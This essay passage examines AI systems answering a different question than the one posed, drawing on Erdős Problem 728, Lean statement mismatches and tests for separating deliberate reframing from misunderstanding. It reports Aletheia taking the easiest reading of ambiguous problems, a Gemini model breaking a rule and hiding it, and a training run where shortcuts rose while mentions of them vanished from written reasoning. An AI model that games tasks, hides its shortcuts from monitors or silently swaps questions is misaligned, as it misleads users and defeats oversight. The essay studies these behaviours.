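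Thomas and colleagues warn that systems built for these interviews may not work on parliamentary debates or press briefings. A chatbot's replies resemble the interviews far less than those debates and briefings do.

Prompted models should still transfer better than encoders trained on the presidents' answers, since developers can rewrite a prompt for a new setting. Sage and Greco's prompt would be a reasonable starting point. It has the model identify the kind of answer needed, such as a yes or no, a person or a number, and decide whether the reply provides it. The question about deaths needs a yes or no about deaths, which the reply about admissions doesn't contain. The prompt would still miss the answer about the two cars, because "2.3 hours" is a time, as the question requires. To catch that answer, a detector would have to work out that the cars never meet.

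## When a proof settles a different problem

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. If a model's proof passes, a mathematician can trust that it is correct, but the check doesn't show whether the model proved what the mathematician wanted to know.

### What a proof checker confirms

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. Its small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A Lean file also contains the exact statement that the proof establishes, so a detector doesn't need to reconstruct the problem from its solution, as RCoT did with word problems. But the posed question is usually in English, and somebody has to decide whether the formal statement matches it.

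*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open conjectures, and gives examples of mismatches between a formal statement and the intended problem. In one, a contributor tried to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and those above the polynomial's degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial fitted the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been true but empty. In another example, 1/2 × 2 equals 1 if Lean treats the numbers as fractions, but 0 if it treats them as whole numbers, because 1/2 then rounds down to 0. If the question doesn't specify the type of number, a solver can prove either answer and the kernel will accept it.

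Contributors have fixed 291 mismatches in the collection. About 87% arose when someone translated a clear English statement into Lean. In another 8%, the English version relied on a convention that experts take for granted. In the remaining 16 cases the source was wrong, usually because of a copying error. Only one of these, concerning Erdős Problem 728, was a mathematical error.

### Erdős Problem 728

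The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left a large number of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, collects on a website. Number 728 comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős and three co-authors. Take a small positive number ε and any positive number C. As the website first worded it, the problem was whether there are whole numbers a, b and n such that

- a and b are both larger than εn,
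- a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, and
- a + b − n is larger than C log n.

Here a! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to a.

The choice a = b = n is a trivial solution. Then a + b − n is also n, so the second condition only requires n! × n! to divide itself. The other two conditions hold for any large enough n, because n eventually exceeds any multiple of its logarithm. With C = 10, for example, n = 100 works, since 10 log 100 is about 46.

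The wording lacked a condition to exclude such solutions. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, the collection's page on the problem, identifies the missing condition as one that keeps a + b close to n, and adds an upper limit. Bloom's website suggested a different fix, which is that neither a nor b may be close to n, and *Open-access mathematical research insights* reproduces it. All the versions in this table keep the divisibility condition.

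| Version | Size of a and b | Size of a + b − n | Does a = b = n work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | More than εn | More than C log n | Yes, for every large n |
| Google DeepMind's repair | More than εn, for small ε | Between C log n and C′ log n, for any C′ above C | Not for large n |
| The website's suggestion | More than εn, at most (1 − ε)n | More than C log n | No |
| Result proved in January 2026 | From εn to (1 − ε)n | Between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, for any C₁ below C₂ | No |

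The upper limit is the stricter fix. If a + b is only slightly larger than n and each number is at least a fixed fraction of n, then neither number can be close to n.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts how AI systems reached the result. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, had used it to write a proof in Lean. The website's wording of the problem was still vague then. Participants in the site's forum agreed that the proof settled one version of the problem and was only a partial result.

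The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version that the participants had by then identified as intended. The model replied that it could, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof. The proof shows that there are infinitely many solutions of the kind in the table's last row. It sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, where k is about the size of log n. It then counts the carries when adding m to itself in different number bases to show that some values of m satisfy the divisibility condition. This takes several pages, compared with one line for checking a = b = n.

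Lean could check both proofs, but the forum participants recognised the first as only a partial result by discussing what Erdős had wanted to know. The mathematician Terence Tao later observed that the problem's poor original formulation was part of the reason an AI system was the first to address it explicitly.

### Why the literal answer was wrong

"Yes, take a = b = n" is true and fits the original wording, but it doesn't answer the question posed, because the context rules out the literal reading. Four mathematicians would not have published an open problem that a reader can settle in one line. Erdős had also proved that in a stricter version, where a! × b! must divide n! alone, a + b − n is at most a constant multiple of log n. The new question was presumably whether the extra factor allows a larger gap, which a = b = n does not answer.

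By contrast, the trivial answer is the right one for the altered puzzles, such as the one with permanently infertile rabbits. A model will therefore do badly on Problem 728 if it always follows the literal wording, and badly on the altered puzzles if it always repairs odd wording. The literal question is suspiciously easy in both cases, so a detector needs information about where the question came from to tell them apart.

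A literal answer can still be useful if it points out the flaw in the question. The team for Google DeepMind's automated prover, AlphaProof, pointed out another family of trivial solutions to Problem 728, in which a and b are very large. A model could likewise give the trivial solution, note that a condition seems to be missing, and then attempt the problem that was probably intended. The reader would then know that the model had changed the question.

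### Seven hundred open problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, measured how often correct solutions miss the intended problem. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. The agent, which checks its own work in ordinary language, returned 212 solutions as potentially correct, and mathematicians then graded them.

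| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 |

Of the 200 solutions with a definite verdict, 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, but only 13 (6.5%) also addressed the intended problem. A perfect correctness checker would have passed all 63, although 79% of them answered a different question. Nine of the 13 were for problems already solved in the literature.

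Some of the 50 failures came from omissions or copying errors on the website or in Erdős's own papers. More often, the cause was a technical term with several valid meanings. Bloom's site explains which meanings it uses, but the researchers did not give Aletheia those explanations. Many of these substitutions therefore happened because the model lacked information that a human visitor would have had.

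The team's companion paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), reports that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to misinterpret it "in a way that is easiest to answer", even when a human expert would consider that reading obviously unintended. The paper compares this to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task.

The counts from the 700 problems are weaker evidence for such a tendency than they look, because they include only solutions that passed the agent's own check. Suppose a model chose readings at random. It would often succeed on the easy ones but usually return nothing or a flawed proof on the hard ones, so most of its correct solutions would address easy readings even though it had no preference for them. To measure a preference, researchers would need to record which reading the model chose on all 700 problems, including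 those it failed to solve.

Misreading was much rarer on FirstProof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians took from their own unpublished research. Two runs of Aletheia produced 12 solutions in total, and the experts classed only one as a misinterpretation. The other run answered that problem correctly from the same text. More careful wording of the problems may explain the lower rate, but the runs also used newer versions of Gemini.

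An unexpectedly easy solution is a useful warning that an answer may miss the intended problem, but a nontrivial answer can miss it too. Problem 75 is about whether a certain infinite network exists. Aletheia found a correct solution to the website's version by applying a substantial theorem from 2020. Outside experts then told the team that the intended problem also limits how many points the network may have. The website had accurately copied the problem from a paper in which Erdős misstated it, so comparing the two would not have revealed the mistake. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in two other papers.

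### Reviewing and correcting statements

The main safeguard is for experts to read the statement. At *Formal Conjectures*, people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. They also encourage contributors to prove simple facts about any new definition. For example, trying to prove that x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the error, because the faulty definition made that proof impossible.

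The maintainers also regularly run automated provers such as AlphaProof on the collection. When they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find faulty statements rather than new mathematics, so they check by hand any result about an open conjecture. Because the collection is public, outsiders can also report errors, and the maintainers pass corrections to the original sources.

Despite these measures, an audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, and four were impossible to prove as written. Only three were weaker than intended, so a correct proof might settle an easier problem. The sample contained solved problems and simpler supporting statements but no open conjectures. The error rate could be higher for open conjectures because nobody has yet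 tested those statements by proving them.

*OEIS Open* (2026) reports a better result for conjectures about number sequences that an AI system had translated into Lean. Human reviewers checked all 44 that an automated prover had resolved and found no mistranslations. This is encouraging because flawed statements are often easier to prove, so they should be common among the resolved ones. But finding none in 44 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%, and *OEIS Open* reports that the full set of 492 likely contains some mistranslations.

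### Fixing the reading in advance

A problem's answer can depend on how its wording is interpreted. On one part of Erdős Problem 741, an AI system disproved the claim under one meaning of "density" and proved it under another, and the claim remains open under a third. The system had attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, which came from seven problems. It unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. Researchers who choose an interpretation after seeing a proof may be tempted to pick the one the proof fits.

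Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, avoid this mismatch by deciding what each problem means before a model attempts it. Their benchmark consists of 68 conjectures, each with a single Lean statement that a model must prove or disprove. When an ill-posed problem allowed several readings, Bloom chose the one that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. Fifty statements came from *Formal Conjectures*. An automated system wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked each of those against the original problem.

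In the main test, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and in further attempts three more. The model can't gain anything by finding an easier reading, so any remaining mismatch is between the benchmark's statements and what Erdős meant. Choosing the hardest question protects against trivial versions, but Erdős may have meant a different one.

The same method works outside benchmarks. OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Its Lean proof used a statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, with only technical adjustments, so mathematicians could examine the statement separately from the proof, knowing that nobody had written it to suit that proof.

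### Comparing two formal statements

If an expert has approved a formal statement, a program can check whether a model proved the same one. The strictest test requires an exact match. Adamczewski and Bloom use a program called Comparator that accepts a proof only if its statement and every definition behind it are identical to the approved versions. A model therefore can't pass by proving a similar-looking theorem or by redefining a term to make the problem trivial. But an exact match is too strict for comparing statements written by different people, because it would reject a harmless change such as writing "a + b > n + C log n" instead of "a + b − n > C log n".

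A more flexible test uses an automated prover to try to derive each statement from the other. If the prover succeeds in both directions, the statements are logically equivalent. They may still mean different things, because any two proved theorems are logically equivalent. A prover that can establish the second theorem on its own can also derive it from the first without using the first.

This could go wrong with Problem 728, because the trivial and intended versions are both true. A prover with access to the January proof could prove the intended version without using the trivial one, and the test would treat them as the same problem. To prevent this, the test has to restrict the prover to short, routine steps. It will then sometimes fail to match two statements that mean the same thing, because linking them takes a longer argument.

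Both tests depend on the approved statement being right. If an expert had approved the original version of Problem 728, a proof that a = b = n works would have passed both.

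## Telling deliberate reframing from misunderstanding

A true answer to the wrong question can come from a model that misread the question or from one that read it correctly. To classify a substitution as deliberate reframing, one needs evidence for two claims:

1. The model represented the posed question correctly when it wrote the response.
2. Something other than its reading led it to a different question, such as a policy on sensitive subjects or a gap in the document it was using.

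To attribute a response to misunderstanding, one has to show that the model represented the question incorrectly and that this error caused the response, so that correcting the reading would correct the answer. The error alone isn't enough, because a model can misread a question that it would have avoided even if it had read it correctly.

Suppose again that a user asks "Did the drug reduce deaths?" and the model replies "The drug cut hospital admissions by 20%." The model could have arrived at this reply in at least four ways.

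| What happened | Classification |
|---|---|
| The model took "deaths" to mean bad outcomes in general. | Misunderstanding |
| It looked for deaths in the trial report, found none and gave the nearest figure. | Undisclosed reframing |
| It found that deaths had not fallen, but training had taught it to lead with good news. | Undisclosed reframing |
| It started looking for deaths, then lost track of the question in a long report. | A lapse, closer to misunderstanding because the correct reading no longer guided the reply |

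The reply is the same in all four cases, so studying it more closely won't separate them. Thomas and colleagues, who label presidents' answers, acknowledge this limit. They say CLARITY does not aim to produce "definitive judgments about a speaker's honesty, intent, or moral character", and they warn against using automatic labels as stand-alone evidence about a politician. They also note that people watching an interview can draw on hesitation, tone and gesture, which a transcript leaves out.

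Most of the useful evidence about whether a model reframed a question deliberately or misunderstood it comes from asking the question again with one detail changed and no memory of the first attempt. A researcher can't do this with a human speaker, such as a president. The model's answers are also the only behavior to compare, since it makes no gestures.

### What the response admits

If a model writes "The trial did not report deaths, but the drug cut hospital admissions by 20%", it clearly interpreted the question as one about deaths. Such a statement is the easiest evidence to collect about how a model interpreted a question.

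When Hao and colleagues read through flawed responses to the factual questions in FAITHQA, they found that models often acknowledged that a response might not fully satisfy the question, then gave the wrong answer anyway. This tended to happen when the wrong answer was a famous one, such as Magellan in the question about explorers from Spain. Hao and colleagues suggest that models do this because their training encourages them to explain their reasoning. They see a similar pattern when models call a missing article hypothetical and then invent it.

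They conclude that models know when they are leaving something out. That may be true, but the evidence is a set of examples from 2024 models, with no count of how often it happens. The order of the response also matters. GPT-4o named Magellan first and mentioned afterwards that he was born in Portugal. Since a model writes its response in order, the remark shows that GPT-4o was taking the Spanish requirement into account when it defended the choice, but not necessarily when it made the choice. An acknowledgement that comes before the answer is better evidence that the model reframed the question deliberately.

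If a model doesn't report that it changed the question, we can infer very little about whether it misread the question or deliberately reframed it. A model that misread the question has no deliberate change to report, and a model that reframed it may not report the change.

### Asking the model what the question was

Another check is to prompt the model to restate the question after it has answered. If the restatement is about hospital admissions, the model probably misread the question. A correct restatement is weaker evidence of deliberate reframing than it seems.

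Here is an invented example. Suppose that 20% of a model's substitutions are deliberate, and that the model restates the question correctly after 90% of those and after 50% of its misunderstandings. Out of 1,000 substitutions, the results would be:

| | Deliberate reframing | Misunderstanding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct restatement | 180 | 400 | 580 |
| Wrong restatement | 20 | 400 | 420 |
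| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The chance that a substitution was deliberate, given a correct restatement, is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 31%

A correct restatement therefore raises the chance of deliberate reframing from 20% to 31%, and misunderstanding is still more than twice as likely. A wrong restatement lowers the chance to about 5% (20/420). These figures depend heavily on how often a model restates a question correctly after misreading it. If it did so after only 10% of misunderstandings, a correct restatement would raise the chance to 69%.

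Ten per cent would probably be too low for a plain request to restate the question, because a model that misunderstood it could still copy it from the conversation, and the request prompts a second look. Such a model would be less likely to pass a test such as "If admissions fell but just as many patients died, would the answer be yes or no?" Asking for the restatement *before* the answer avoids hindsight but changes the behaviour under study, since setting out the task first made Claude Sonnet 4.5 far more accurate in Jo's car-wash experiment.

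None of the experiments discussed so far had models restate a question after substituting another. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, did something related with ambiguous questions. They drew 1,000 questions from an existing dataset, of which annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because different actresses played her in the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Ten models answered the questions and, in a separate run, judged whether each one was ambiguous. These are some of the results when the models had no retrieved documents to help them:

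| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked for clarification when answering ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

When asked outright whether questions were ambiguous, most of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they had to answer the same questions, seven of the ten asked for clarification less than 1% of the time, and six never refused to answer. The models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. Su and Cardie conclude that models detect ambiguity but don't show it, and suspect that training rewards direct answers.

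The middle column of the table weakens that conclusion. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones, so its 69.7% reflects a tendency to answer "ambiguous" and very little ability to recognize ambiguity. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet called ambiguous questions ambiguous more often than clear ones, but only by about 24 percentage points. The prompt also defined ambiguity and asked for a list of possible interpretations, which encourages a model to look for problems it may not have detected while answering. A restatement test has the same weakness, because what a model can say about a question when asked is not always what guided its answer.

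Unlike in the other cases here, a model that silently picks a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question has still answered it. These models are also fairly old. The experiment is most useful for its method, particularly its inclusion of clear questions. Without them, the first column would have looked much more impressive.

### Rewording the question

If a model misread the wording, clearer wording should help. One could ask, "Did fewer patients die in the group that took the drug?" A model that now reports deaths probably misunderstood the original question. If it reports hospital admissions under every wording, the phrasing is less likely to be the cause.

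A model can misread a question the same way however it is phrased, so a consistent answer doesn't show that the model is deliberately reframing the question. Most of the models in *The Model Says Walk* preferred walking in every phrasing of the car-wash question, apparently because they associated short distances with walking.

Rewording the question works better when it targets one specific misreading. To test whether models were correcting supposed typos, Yan and colleagues assured them that the altered problems contained no mistakes. This helped only a little, which is a reason to look for other causes. A rewording such as "Do not tell me about hospital admissions" is harder to interpret, because it could either correct a misreading or forbid the substitute answer.

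### Changing the subject but not the difficulty

A policy on sensitive subjects should affect sensitive questions but not equally difficult harmless ones. Suppose a researcher writes two short reports with identical tables, one about a drug trial in patients and the other about a feed additive for calves, and asks the model whether deaths fell in each. If the model answers correctly for the calves but reports hospital admissions instead of deaths for the patients, it evidently can read the table and do the arithmetic, and the subject made the difference.

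Asking a matching harmless question could add a good deal to a restatement test. In the earlier invented example, the model restated the question correctly in 580 substitutions, 180 of them deliberate. Suppose it answers the matching harmless question correctly in 80% of the deliberate cases and 20% of the misunderstandings. Then 144 deliberate cases and 80 misunderstandings pass both tests, so the chance that a substitution was deliberate rises from 31% to 64%. This calculation assumes the two tests fail independently. In practice, a model that reads well will tend to pass both, so the second test will add less than the calculation suggests.

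*Pushback in a Haystack* reports a roughly similar experiment, but it varied the speaker's authority rather than the subject's sensitivity. The researchers turned items from a multiple-choice exam into false statements and gave them to seven models in five languages. In one version, a user asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms related to the statement, or a professor asked for academic papers. Some prompts also gave a source for the statement, such as a textbook or a friend.

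Models generally challenged false statements less often when asked for search terms or papers than when asked directly whether the statements were true. They also challenged a statement less often when it was attributed to a textbook rather than a friend. The statement stayed the same, so the difference can't come from how hard it was to check.

The comparison between direct checks and requests for resources doesn't isolate reframing, because the task changed too. A student who asks for search terms hasn't asked whether the statement is true. The comparison between a textbook and a friend isolates reframing better because it keeps the task fixed. But a textbook is usually more reliable than a friend, so there is some reason to defer to the textbook when a model's own answer is uncertain.

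Making a question sound more sensitive can also cause a model to misread it. A programmer who asks how to kill a process wants to stop a program, but a model trained to be careful about violence might misread "kill". It would then answer a harmless rewording correctly and the original badly, as it would if it were deliberately reframing sensitive questions. One can check for this by testing several sensitive questions that don't share a suspicious word.

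### Asking many times

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different replies. Suppose a model is asked about deaths, and it reports deaths in 6 runs out of 20 and admissions in the other 14. It can clearly understand the question at least sometimes. But it may have misread the question in the 14 runs, so the mixed results don't show whether it reframed the question deliberately or misunderstood it.

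Making the same substitution in all 20 attempts still doesn't show whether a model reframed the question deliberately, since a consistent policy and a consistent misunderstanding would both produce that result. Nor does it show that the model always fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no correct answers to the plain car-wash question in 20 attempts, which is compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%.

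Repeated runs mainly help make the other tests precise. One reply about calves and one about patients could differ by chance. If 18 of 20 replies were correct for the calves and only 6 of 20 for the patients, the difference would be hard to explain by chance.

### Reading the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply. If that reasoning contains "The user asks about deaths, the report doesn't give them, so I'll mention admissions instead", that is evidence that the model understood the question and answered a different one because the report lacked the information. Models are sometimes this explicit. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a case in which Gemini 3 identified in its reasoning both a rule and a way to comply with it, then broke the rule and hid this from the user.

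A model's reasoning can also contain a suspiciously convenient misreading. The mathematical agent Aletheia tended to choose whichever reading of an ambiguous problem was easiest to answer. If a model considers the right reading, rejects it for weak reasons and adopts one that makes the task trivial, it has misread the question, but the ease of the task may have influenced its choice. Misunderstanding and deliberate reframing overlap in such a case, and a researcher would do better to record both the misreading and its convenience than to force a choice between the two categories.

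The greater difficulty is that a model can leave the relevant step out of its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning a high score without doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them, which someone relying on the reasoning would have missed, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

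Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, so the percentages don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

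The figures show that training can stop a model from mentioning a behaviour without stopping the behaviour, so reasoning that never mentions deaths is poor evidence that the model overlooked them. They don't measure how often models conceal a substituted question, because taking a shortcut is a different behaviour. A model can cheat on a programming test while understanding the task perfectly, and it can answer the wrong question when no score is at stake.

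Developers may not be able to rely on a model's written reasoning as evidence for long. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist. OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. Outsiders sometimes can't read the reasoning at all. *Pushback in a Haystack* examines the reasoning of several models but not of GPT-5.5, because OpenAI does not show that model's reasoning to developers who use it.

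### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity may reveal something missing from its reply and reasoning. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, studied this for false premises in five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and annotators had marked which ones rested on a false assumption. Wagner recorded each model's internal state at the end of the question, before it began its reply, and trained a small classifier on these states to detect false premises.

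The table compares this with other signals, using 500 questions of each kind. The scores are AUROC, so 50% is guessing.

| Signal | Range across the five models |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its own answer | 50–58% |
| The model's verdict when asked whether the question's assumptions are sound | 43–67% |
| The words of the question, with no language model | 59% |
| A trained classifier reading the internal state | 69–73% |
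| The direction between the average internal states for sound and false-premise questions | 74–78% |

The models' internal states contained more information about false premises than the models gave when asked. We would expect such a gap if models detected a problem with a question but answered it anyway. It also agrees with Peng and colleagues' earlier hint that models contain information about unanswerable questions that their answers leave out.

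The row for words alone is an important control. On another dataset, the internal classifier scored between 97% and 99%, but a program that saw only the words of the questions scored 87%. The unanswerable questions in that dataset came from different sources and covered different subjects than the answerable ones, so vocabulary provided much of the signal. The Reddit questions all came from one forum, and their words were much less predictive.

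The remaining gap does not prove deliberate reframing, for two reasons. First, a detector with a score of about 75% will misjudge many individual questions, so it is more useful for describing a model's tendencies than for explaining one reply. Second, a classifier can find information that the model never uses. To show that the information matters, a researcher would have to change the internal state and see whether the reply changes. Wagner did not do this, though the paper cites two earlier studies that did for unanswerable questions.

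Distinguishing a question about deaths from one about admissions would take a different classifier. It would need to be applied to the model's internal state as the model writes "hospital admissions", because the test would be too easy at the end of the question, where the word "deaths" has just appeared. If the state still represents the question about deaths then, and strengthening that signal doesn't change the reply, a misreading becomes unlikely. Question-answer orthogonal decomposition also uses internal states, but Yao and colleagues used it only to detect factual errors.

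### When changing the question is right

Deliberate reframing is often the best thing a model can do, for example when a question rests on a false premise. If a user asks why a drug reduced deaths when it didn't, the model might reply, "Deaths were the same in both groups, but fewer patients went to hospital," and then explain the drop in hospital admissions. A missing document or a dangerous request can also justify answering a different question.

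OpenAI's published guidance on safe completions treats openness as part of a good response in such cases, and openness is also a sensible test for reframing in general. The response should state that it isn't answering the question posed, give the reason, and offer something close to what the user needs.

A model can challenge false premises reliably only if it can tell which premises are false, and instructing it to check them may not be enough. Wagner gave Llama 3.1 8B 120 questions with a false premise and 120 sound ones. With an ordinary prompt, it explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When the prompt asked it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions, in one case by denying that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. Given the same instruction, Qwen2.5-7B contradicted users more or less at random,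 challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions.

Wagner then added the instruction only when the internal classifier flagged a question as suspicious. Llama now challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. In this sample, where half the questions had a false premise, the share of its challenges that were justified rose from 56% to 75%. Only about a quarter of questions on the forum itself have a false premise, and at that rate the justified share would rise from about 30% to 50%. These are small models, and larger ones may identify false premises more accurately.

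Readers also have to notice a challenge, and *Pushback in a Haystack* gives reasons to doubt that they will. In replies to the students and professors, models often softened a correction, for instance by calling a false statement "an oversimplification". Of these replies, 29.4% mixed a correction with praise or agreement, and most models tended to put the agreement first. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed the two in 60.1% of its replies. The replies averaged almost 47 lines, and the correction usually took up two or three.

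To find out whether people notice, the researchers showed model replies to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers. Each person saw five false statements, each with a reply, and rated each statement's accuracy on a five-point scale before and after reading the reply. The researchers presented the study as an evaluation of search suggestions and asked participants to list three search terms from each reply, so that they would read for a purpose other than fact-checking, as they would in ordinary use. There were four kinds of reply: an explicit correction, an indirect correction, agreement followed by an indirect correction, and agreement alone.

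| | Ratings that called the false statement inaccurate after an indirect correction | After an explicit correction |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 28.7% | 46.7% |
| German speakers | 28.6% | 43.8% |

Among English and German speakers, only explicit corrections reliably changed people's ratings in the right direction. Even then, people rated the statement inaccurate less than half the time. Among Chinese speakers, the only replies that significantly changed ratings were those that agreed first and then corrected indirectly. The researchers offer no firm explanation for this difference. Language may not be the cause, because the Chinese participants were also more highly educated. The groups were small, with about 25 people for each combination of language and reply if the researchers divided participants evenly.

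These findings are a reason to count a reframing as open only if a reader who isn't looking for it would notice it. A detector that searches for an admission would classify a reply as open if its thirtieth line said that mortality data "remain an area of interest", but many readers of that reply would conclude that the drug saves lives. Explicit wording helps readers notice the reframing, at least if they speak English or German. Putting the admission in the first sentence probably helps too, although the experiment didn't test position separately.

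Developers can also make models more likely to challenge a statement. When the researchers made each reply begin with "Wait a minute", models pushed back more often. In English, some did so as often as when a user asked directly whether a statement was true. But they sometimes pushed back against true statements too, much as Wagner's models did.

### Whether intent is the right word

One objection to this distinction is that language models don't have intentions, so asking whether they meant to change the question makes no sense. Training adjusts a model until it produces text that people or other programs score highly. A model trained to lead with good news about drugs has nothing to gain from doing so, and calling its reply deliberate may suggest that it planned a reply it gave only out of habit. Calling the reply deliberate also encourages people to trust the model's own account of its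 motives, which is more text from the same process.

This objection is fair when applied to the word "deliberate", which could be replaced with "policy-dependent" without changing the argument, but it is less persuasive against the distinction itself. The two claims at the start of this section are about what information the model represented and what its reply depended on. Neither requires the model to have desires or awareness, and the tests described above can make either claim more or less likely.

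The distinction also matters because the two problems need different remedies. A model that misreads altered puzzles needs clearer prompts or training on variants of famous questions. If a model reads the question correctly but avoids it because of a policy, rewording the question will achieve little, and the developer has to change the policy or make the model disclose it. If the cause is a missing document, the developer can supply it or reward the model for saying that it is missing.

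The wrong remedy can make things worse. Rewarding requests for clarification might suit GPT-4.1, which could partly tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B could barely tell them apart, so the same reward would probably teach it to ask for clarification when the question was already clear. Requiring models to disclose any change of question can help with a model that read "deaths" correctly but reported admissions, but not with one that misread "deaths", because it would not have detected a change to disclose.
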